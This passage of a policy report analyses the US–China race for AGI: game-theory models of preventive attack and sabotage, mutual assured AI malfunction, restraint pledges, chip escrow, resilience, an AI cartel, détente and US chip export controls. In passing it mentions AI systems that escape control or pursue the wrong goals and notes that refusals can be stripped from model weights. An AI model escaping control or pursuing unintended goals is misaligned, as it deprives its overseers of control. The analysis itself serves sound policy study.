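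A simple calculation shows how confident a trailing government would have to be to justify an attack. Let x be the chance that its rival's lead would prove decisive, s the chance that an attack would stop the rival, and w the chance that it would start a nuclear war. Suppose the government thinks nuclear war and domination equally bad, and counts each as a loss of 1. Its expected loss is x if it waits and w + (1 − w)(1 − s)x if it attacks. Attacking is better only if

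x > w / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − s)].

| Chance that the attack starts a nuclear war | x needed if the attack has a 10% chance of working | x needed if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they show that how certain a government must be depends heavily on the kind of attack. To justify bombing a nuclear power's data centres with little prospect of success, a government would have to be nearly certain that it was about to lose everything. A slight suspicion would be enough to justify covert sabotage that was very unlikely to start a war. Fearon's argument about retaliation, if governments accept it, lowers x and raises w, both of which weaken the case for a major attack.

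### The prediction of mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang expect any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage from its rivals. Spies and hackers could quietly spoil the training of a new model. If that failed, a rival could attack power supplies or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The three call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they want governments to state how they would respond to particular actions and to put data centres far from cities.

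The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Under mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation discourages both sides from attacking, but MAIM works only if countries are willing to attack first, based on what they believe a rival is building. It therefore has the same problem that Debs and Monteiro found with secret weapons programmes, which is that states acting on suspicion will sometimes attack a rival that isn't building what they suspect.

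Mueller adds that the trailing country may not fear retaliation in kind. Citing an earlier RAND reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that he wrote with two colleagues, he suggests that a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to destroy a stronger one. He also doubts that an attacker could easily cripple American AI, because the industry is large and varied, with many duplicate facilities. If he is right, an attack would be far from certain to succeed, and a leading country might press ahead despite the risk of one.

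Another reply, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack one another. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it. Their aim is for the country to survive however the technology develops.

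Game theory gives some support to the prediction of sabotage, but not to the hope that sabotage will keep the peace. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. In a single interaction, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to the choice of whether to accelerate AI development.

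Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can do better than mutual sabotage, because each can punish the other later. Suppose that in each period both countries score 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it scores 5 and its victim scores 0. If one act of sabotage would end all restraint, both do best to hold back as long as they value the next period at least half as much as this one. If they value it 90 per cent as much, they still do best to hold back unless they think the chance that the race will end for good is above 44 per cent in each period. A decisive advantage would end the race, so countries that believe one is near have less to fear from later punishment, which is the main reason for restraint.

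### Belief and ambiguity

Mueller's central point is that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that thought its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike could attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. He advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but admits that Washington has less influence over these beliefs than companies with a financial interest in bold claims. Clark sees a dilemma, because explaining to leaders how powerful AGI might become could also make them more willing to use force.

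Mueller doesn't expect the belief that an AI lead would be decisive to cause a war by itself, because deterrence would also have to fail. The damage from a major war between great powers is obvious, and leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. He worries more about small attacks that seem low-risk and easy to deny. The victim of a cyberattack or an assassination might never learn who was responsible, so threats of punishment do little to prevent such attacks. If the victim did find out, its response could lead to a much larger conflict.

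Kreps thinks the years before AGI are the most dangerous, when each government has to guess how far its rival has got. Progress in AI is harder to measure than missile stockpiles because it lies in private code, data and computer clusters. She compares this period to 1945–62, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other in repeated crises. Faster progress could therefore be safer if it shortened this period. She also hopes that AGI would help governments predict how an opponent would react to their moves.

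Kreps's argument depends on governments and rival companies being able to see published test results, the amount of computing power in use and other signs of progress. In an intense race they have reasons to hide these things, and Kreps admits that China might see secrecy as an advantage. Brundage thinks the problem is speed. Companies already cut corners on safety to keep up with competitors, and a government that had only weeks to respond to a rival's breakthrough might feel it had to strike on incomplete information.

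Uncertainty about how large or close the danger is might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. The missile gap of the late 1950s supports the second possibility, since Americans who wrongly believed they were behind mostly demanded more missiles rather than a preventive attack.

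Mueller and Kreps describe different kinds of uncertainty. A government can be unsure how close its rival is to AGI, or how much AGI would matter. Ignorance of the rival's progress is far more dangerous if leaders are convinced that AGI would be decisive, since otherwise they have little reason to attack over a lead they cannot confirm.

### If China stays behind

The United States currently leads China in AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American AI closely, because the United States probably cannot keep its projects secret. China would then learn of a serious threat about as soon as it existed. But influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far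 more capable than any human. If they are wrong, China might keep investing in other approaches and notice the danger late.

CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, expecting to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. A government with this outlook would have much more reason to spy on American laboratories than to bomb them.

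China would be more likely to attack if it stopped believing that it could catch up with the United States in AI. It would have to think that the Americans could protect their models from theft, that their lead would last, and that Washington meant to use it against China. American talk of dominance encourages the last belief. Even then, open strikes on the American mainland would invite retaliation from a nuclear arsenal much larger than China's, so sabotage would remain the more attractive choice.

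### If China gets ahead

Americans have more openly discussed using force in the opposite case, where China takes the lead. Stokes thinks China could surprise the United States with a breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. He recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The options considered would include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system.

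At an online event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Planners would also have to choose targets and weapons, and consider whether a strike would lead to a general war. Data centres have already been attacked in a conflict with the United States, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was hitting a company's buildings in the Gulf, whereas American bombers would be attacking Chinese territory.

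William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres for what they might do in future. Stokes recommended only that officials study the option, and a government that has examined a plan closely may be more willing to reject it. The Joint Chiefs' 1960s study of bombing China's nuclear plants showed how hard the operation would be. Those discussions stayed secret for decades, but Chinese leaders can read about this one now, which gives them a reason to hide and protect their most advanced systems.

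Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. He thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify this legally and morally, but notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to steal technological secrets. Copying fits his wider argument better than bombing does, because if a country needs time to turn AGI into power, its rival has time to copy it. Copying also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance that the Chinese lead would be decisive. Britain responded to the French ironclad in a similar way, but it had the important advantage of possessing the ship's drawings.

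### What simulations can show

No war has been fought over AGI, so researchers use games to explore what people might do. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game, Intelligence Rising, in which players take the roles of the main actors in the AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. Its developers drew lessons from 43 games over four years, in which governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern grew over time.

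Players in these games sometimes start a war without being instructed to, which shows that the motive for an attack is easy to understand. The games are much weaker evidence of how often real governments would attack. The rules make radically transformative AI possible from the start, so players do not have to be persuaded of the most disputed part of the argument, and they risk nothing by attacking. Even if none of the 43 games had ended in an attack, the underlying attack rate could have been as high as 7 per cent, and that rate would apply only to people playing this game.

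RAND's Day After AGI exercises imitate a meeting of presidential advisers. According to *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), each exercise presents an acute crisis for the United States that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the participants as they work out what the crisis means. This format is better suited to finding gaps in American preparations than to predicting a war. For example, participants may discover that they don't know who could order a data centre to shut down, or what evidence would convince them that a rival had AGI.

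Researchers can learn more about causes by running the same simulated crisis many times and changing one feature. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, did this with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some had a secret cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system might be vulnerable.

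Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who trusted their cyber weapon too much posed the greater danger, because they became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. But vulnerability led some players to automate their nuclear forces or delegate launch authority, which could make an accidental war more likely. The experiment did not involve AGI, but it counts against Kreps's view that ambiguity is the main danger. It fits better with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the country already holding the advantage is more likely to attack.

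## Ways to live with a rival's AI lead

If the country that is ahead in AI is also the more likely attacker, a trailing government needs either good reason to think the leader will leave it alone or a way to survive if the leader doesn't. Researchers proposed several ways to do this in 2025 and 2026. The leader could bind itself not to exploit its advantage, the trailing country could make itself hard to defeat, or the two could agree on rules for military AI or on a slower pace of development.

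### Restraint by the leader

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They are unsure that AI will ever give a country a decisive advantage, but a rival might attack first merely because it feared such an advantage, so reassurance could be useful either way. They discuss two kinds of measures. Costly signals are sacrifices that show what the United States intends or reduce what it would gain from aggression. Foreclosure guarantees are actions that would make aggression difficult or impossible later.

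Any such measure faces two obstacles. The first, which Patell and Guest call power shift, is a version of the commitment problem. The leader has to keep its promise after it has become far stronger, when a penalty that looks large today may look trivial. The second is type shift, a change in the leader's intentions. By the time the promise matters, a new president may want different things, or the same one may have grown more ambitious once domination is within reach.

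The kinds of signal differ in when the country pays for them.

| Signal | When the country pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | Restrains it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Funding research on AI that obeys rules | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that research for years | None |
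| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Leaving assets with a third country | Restrains it if the forfeit exceeds the gain |

Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive government is also willing to bear them. It expects to gain more than a restrained government would after avoiding a preventive attack, so it has even more reason to avoid one.

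The simplest signal is a public pledge never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. In Patell and Guest's model, the United States first decides whether to make the pledge. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive government keeps the pledge only if the loss from breaking it would be at least as large as the gain from domination.

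Suppose that the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 30 if it fought a preventive war, and that the war would certainly stop the American programme. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30 per cent. It believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the American government will not want to dominate anyone, a 20 per cent chance that it will be mildly tempted because it would gain 4 from domination, and a 40 per cent chance that it will be strongly tempted because it would gain 50. If the United States would lose 5 in reputation by breaking the pledge, the pledge would restrain the mildly tempted government but not the strongly tempted one.

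| How likely a decisive advantage is | Chance of domination without the pledge | Chance with the pledge | Effect of the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 60% | 40% | The rival attacks anyway |
| 60% | 36% | 24% | The rival no longer attacks |

In the second case, a small reassurance is enough to change the rival's decision because the rival has less to fear, not because the pledge binds the United States more tightly. Patell and Guest consider this uncertain case the realistic one. They add that reassurance may have to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

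Even a penalty of 5 may be optimistic. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them. Type shift adds to the rival's risk. If the rival fully trusted the present government but thought each presidential election had a 10 per cent chance of producing an aggressive one, the total risk would be 27 per cent after three elections and 34 per cent after four. The rival in this example would attack if it expected the decisive advantage to arrive after the fourth election.

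Patell and Guest therefore want to combine several weak signals. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could insist on a say before any first strike and reduce the secrecy around weapons that AI helped to design. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a sudden attack with AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. New rules could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the United States was close to having the weapons.

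A foreclosure guarantee would reassure a rival more, if the United States could provide one. It might build only AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to help anyone dominate another country. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would also have to confirm that no secret system existed, which might require tracking computing power across the United States. Even an AI used only for civilian research could invent something with a military use, so a complete guarantee might rule out much of the science that makes AI valuable.

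### Escrow and automatic penalties

Restraining a strongly tempted government would take a penalty much bigger than a loss of reputation. One possibility is escrow, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise not to attack its rival. Money would not work well, because the United States could wait for repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest think computer chips are more promising. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so the arrangement would never have to end. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

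It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, because a loss that would hurt today might mean little to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The United States might also take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike the rival and the chips at the same time. Their answer depends on finding a host that would dare to do this to the strongest country in the world.

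Automatic degradation would not need a host. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, if a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so one veto was enough to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025.

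Those sanctions hurt Iran, whereas automatic degradation would disable the forces of the country that installed it. If the mechanism had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, it would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over twenty years. A rival might also forge the evidence that triggers it. The United States could build new AI systems outside the mechanism's reach, although that would be expensive.

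Neither idea is close to usable. Patell and Guest call them speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to them today. Hardware that could stop chips from running certain kinds of AI might take several years to develop. Many Americans would also object to any concession to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve the United States, because a preventive war would bring it extremely heavy losses even if it won. As a precedent, they point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

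### Resilience

One advantage of resilience is that a country can pursue it without trusting anyone. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on what stabilised the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry. "Rideout" echoes nuclear strategists' term for absorbing an attack and still being able to respond. The strategy combines a sturdier AI industry with defences against AI-enabled forces, and each would discourage a different kind of attack.

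A sturdier industry makes an attack on the United States less attractive because the attack is less likely to succeed. If an attack carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, and China thought such a war as bad as domination, a 50 per cent chance of success would justify attacking only if China were at least 18 per cent sure that the United States would otherwise dominate it. If the chance of success fell to 10 per cent, China would have to be at least 53 per cent sure.

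Countermeasures would make the United States less likely to attack if China were ahead. The United States would be tempted by an attack with the same risk of nuclear war and a 50 per cent chance of success if it saw a 40 per cent chance that China's lead would be decisive. If its countermeasures cut that chance to 15 per cent, the attack would no longer be worth the risk.

Spare capacity can make an industry much harder to destroy. An attacker with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each data centre has a 33 per cent chance of destroying all five if there are five, and an 11 per cent chance of destroying all ten if there are ten. As with nuclear warheads, though, a single cyberattack might disable every site if they all ran the same flawed software.

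Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that rivals can stop a reckless one, but a successful rideout strategy would remove that check. China might also see hardened American data centres as preparation for a dash to AGI, and some defences against AI weapons would themselves be AI weapons. Frelinger and Mueller worry instead that governments will race because they expect the first country to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If the leader's rivals could survive without AGI, being first would be worth less, and the leader would have less reason to hurry.

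Resilience would fail if AGI brought sudden and total superiority. The political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks this is unlikely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to advance through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that a resilient country could reach advanced AI after a rival and still outperform that rival over time.

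Mazarr would combine resilience with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. That promise would restrain the country that felt it was falling behind, whereas Patell and Guest's pledge would restrain the leader. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work, but he sees such promises as a basis for practical cooperation, for instance against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

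### A cartel for military AI

A trailing country would have less to fear if it could tell whether the leader was turning its AI into weapons. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control cannot establish this. Nuclear technology has visible plants and a fairly narrow range of uses, but civilian and military AI overlap so closely that the same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army. An inspector could not tell which it was doing without seeing military and commercial secrets that no government would want to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

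One proposal is to change the technology so that others can tell military AI from civilian AI. A group of leading states and companies, which the proposal calls an AI cartel, would require military systems to carry verifiable watermarks, run on distinct hardware or follow particular safety procedures. The cartel would not need a universal treaty. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, keep other companies out of valuable markets and help with the cost of meeting the standards.

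These incentives depend on catching cheats. Suppose a company could make 10 by secretly selling an unmarked military system, but would lose 3 a year from the following year if the cartel expelled it. If the company values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, expulsion would cost it 27 in today's terms. It would therefore profit from cheating unless the chance of getting caught was above 37 per cent.

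After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union joined five other countries in setting common conditions for nuclear exports. An AI cartel would be similar, but it would also have to restrict its members' own armed forces, whereas the nuclear group mainly restricted what its members sold to others. An army could secretly copy and use an approved civilian model, and the threat of losing customers would not deter it.

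Vaynman and Volpe argue that rivals share an interest in seeing what the other is doing. This is a good reason to join the cartel, but it does not stop a member from breaking the rules once others rely on them. The cartel would probably be more useful for monitoring weapons that armed forces buy in large numbers than for finding a secret AI model in a laboratory.

### Ferguson's AI détente

The historian Niall Ferguson argues for an AI détente in a Hoover Institution paper (2026), using a word associated with the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons but continued to compete. The paper also discusses possible technical limits on language models. They may lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and larger models need more training data than people have written, so developers have to generate some of it artificially. If such limits slowed progress,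 diplomats would have more time to reach an agreement.

The precedent is only partly encouraging. SALT I limited launchers that each side could count by satellite, which isn't possible with AI capabilities. Détente also depended on domestic politics. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, the US Senate never ratified the next agreement, SALT II.

Supporters of an AI détente can reply that some agreements of the 1970s did not involve counting weapons. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to prevent dangerous incidents at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. Their officers met regularly for the rest of the Cold War to discuss complaints. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could produce similar rules, such as a duty to warn the other country about an AI system that had escaped control. Such rules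 would not help the trailing country catch up, but they would make an accident less likely to start a war.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

In RAND's prisoner's dilemma model, the United States and China each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by giving less attention to safety. The first country to get AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as accidents, misuse and war. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half.

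A country that accelerates while the other holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The table shows the results when A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 18.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 78 for that country, 42 for the other | 63 for that country, 27 for the other |
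| Both accelerate | 60 each | 45 each |

When c is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. When c is 25, neither country gains by breaking an agreement to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because the shared loss will happen anyway. It should hold back only if it is more than 72 per cent sure that its rival will too. Even when both governments fear AGI more than they want to be first, they need a way to check on each other.

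Sharing the benefits of AGI can make restraint stable even if the danger stays the same. If the winner shared enough to raise B from 40 to 70, the gain from accelerating would fall to 9, and a shared loss of 10 would deter it. Anything that raised x by making acceleration less effective would also help. So would better evidence of the dangers, but only if it convinced both governments. With B still at 40, if the United States put the shared loss, c, at 25 and China put it at 10, China would accelerate and the United States would follow.

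In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning smaller benefits from ordinary AI as they go. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. Suppose c is 10 and each country gets 5 per round if both hold back, 4 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone. By RAND's formula, restraint is easily stable if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, barely stable at 50 per cent and unstable at 70 per cent. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far off, but that is also when governments will see the least need for one.

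Root's games are about sabotage rather than speed. The two economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but when the game is played once, the countries sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the outcome worse, possibly because it lets an early advantage build up, although repetition can help in the RAND model.

In Root's model, two countries can start to cooperate once he adds dangers that build up for both, including misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals. For example, a country might score 5 by sabotaging a rival that holds back, and 3 when both hold back. If any sabotage also took more than 2 points from each country, sabotaging a restrained rival would leave a country worse off than holding back. Root has in mind cooperation to keep dangerous AI from spreading to others, a more modest aim than a general slowdown.

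Secret acceleration is the main threat to any agreement on pace. RAND recommends that the two governments share information and find ways to verify each other's commitments, citing nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents. The convention is a poor precedent because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it in 1972. Nuclear arms control is more encouraging, but satellites cannot show whether a laboratory is skipping safety tests. Both governments would also have to control their companies, which is an assumption built into the model.

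The model treats the two countries as equals, but a lead makes agreement harder. Suppose that the leader has a 70 per cent chance of getting AGI first when both move at the same pace. That chance rises to 90 per cent if only the leader accelerates and falls to 40 per cent if only the trailing country does. With A and B at 100 and 40 again, accelerating alone would gain the leader 12 and the trailing country 18. If the shared loss is 15, the leader would be willing to slow down together, but the trailing country would not. It would see the offer as a way to freeze the leader's advantage, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

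### If China led

Patell and Guest assume that the United States would be ahead in AI, and leave to future research how other countries could show restraint. Much of their near-term plan relies on the US Congress, but China's legislature does not check its leaders in the same way. Washington might therefore put little trust in a Chinese pledge. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and American officials have often doubted it. Escrow would suit China better, because the penalty would depend on the host country rather than on Chinese politics.

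The United States could pursue the rideout strategy whichever country led, since it requires no cooperation from China. It would probably work much better against a Chinese lead of months than one of many years, because American engineers would have to keep finding ways to counter China's newest weapons. Mazarr's version is less suited to a large Chinese lead, because he wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and he relies on this to prevent panic.

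An AI cartel could include China as the leader, but the United States would have less influence over the rules. American companies might then be the ones to fear losing access to markets and equipment. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, and users who can modify a model may be able to remove its watermarks. Détente and agreed pacing do not depend on which country is ahead. If China led, however, the United States would have more to gain than China from accelerating, and American politicians would have to explain to voters why they had agreed to stay second.

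Whether the United States would tolerate a Chinese lead might depend on how long American officials expected it to last. In one of the exercises by Predd and colleagues, participants playing American officials discussed what to do if China reached AGI before any American company. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first brought a durable advantage. Their views on that question affected how seriously they considered responses that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

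## How the United States and China now treat the AI gap between them

The United States is ahead in AI for now, so nobody has seen how it would treat a Chinese lead. The nearest evidence is how the United States acts as the leader and how China acts while behind. The size of the US lead depends on whether one compares the two countries' best models, their publicly downloadable models, their chips or how widely people use AI.

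### Four measures of the gap

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests of AI models into one index. In January 2026 it reported that every record-setting model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match them, with a range of four to fourteen months. The best models were gaining about fifteen points a year on the index, so a seven-month delay amounted to a gap of about nine points. If the delay stays the same, Chinese developers are improving as fast as American ones but not catching up.

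An index of this kind works best for models that outsiders can test. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a powerful model called Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, so a comparison of public models alone would have understated the American lead. Developers can also train models to do well on familiar tests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed American models most in software engineering and cybersecurity.

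Some leading Chinese developers are no more optimistic about China's position than that office, which might want to find an American lead. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said the gap might be widening.

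China does better in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and most of the strongest are now Chinese. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models were roughly four to eight months behind closed ones. This is only an indirect measure of the gap between the two countries, since American companies release some open models and Chinese companies keep some closed. A study found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads from the model library Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 16 per cent for American models. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times.

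The American lead is much larger in chips. In 2025 Epoch estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its catalogue of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and it sorted machines by location, so China's share excluded the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI chips that year would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. He expected that share to fall over the next two years.

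Adoption is the hardest to measure. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Microsoft, relying partly on usage of its own products, estimated that about 16 per cent of working-age people in China and 28 per cent in the United States used it in the second half of the year. Microsoft has few AI customers in China, so its Chinese figure may be too low. Neither source measures whether people use AI for anything productive. China is well ahead in factories, where it installed more than eight times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2024, although many of these robots use little AI.

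The chip figures will reassure officials who think AGI will go to whoever has the most computing power, but they offer less reassurance to those who agree with Ding that wide use matters more than invention.

### American chip controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The new aim gives it a reason to slow its rival down, whereas it could keep a fixed lead by improving as fast as its rival.

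On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips, along with the equipment and American expertise needed to make them there. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data speed of its best chips and kept selling them to China. A year later the department dropped the limit on data speed and tightened the rest of the rule.

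The main limit is now a total processing performance of 4,800. The department calculates this score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | American policy on sales to China |
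|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Under the limit, but blocked from April to July 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Open to licensed buyers since the decision of December 2025 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Restricted |

The score leaves out memory speed, which matters a lot when a trained model answers questions. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limit, yet its memory is faster than the H100's, the best chip Nvidia was selling when the controls began.

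In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again. The same month it published its AI Action Plan. In the introduction, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommended tracking where advanced chips end up and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also encouraged American companies to sell friendly countries complete AI systems, from chips to applications, so that those countries would not depend on Chinese suppliers.

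Trump relaxed the controls much further on 8 December 2025, when he said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Detailed rules issued in January capped sales to China at half the number that American customers bought and required the chips to be tested in the United States before export. Supporters hoped that Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and that Huawei would lose customers. Critics replied that the United States was selling China what it most lacked.

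In January Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the H200 was not permitted, and by July 2026 few of the chips had shipped to China. In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He said China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. If so, the Chinese government was accepting slower AI progress now to depend less on the United States later. The plan to keep China reliant on Nvidia required China's cooperation, and its supporters seem to have overestimated how much China would give up for better chips.

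American policy then became stricter again. CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reports that on 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Four days later, back from a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted China to have only older chips and would be content to sell it none. He added that China would make its own if Americans refused to sell. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in his cabinet, in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favours selling chips and Bessent is more hawkish.

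Congress may reduce the president's freedom to decide. In December lawmakers planned to add several measures to the annual defence bill, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. These would strengthen congressional oversight of chip licences, track licensed chips, restrict access through cloud services and coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with allies.

The officials in these disputes disagree about how to stay ahead, but hardly any of them suggest that the United States could accept being second. Bessent said in June that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Elbridge Colby, who runs policy at the Pentagon, used milder language in December. He said that Washington wanted "strategic stability" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific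 (The Korea Times, 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*). That rules out trying to ruin China, but not trying to keep it behind. The United States denied Huawei a lead in mobile networks because it had the means to do so, and it has even more leverage over AI chips.

### The case for a commanding lead

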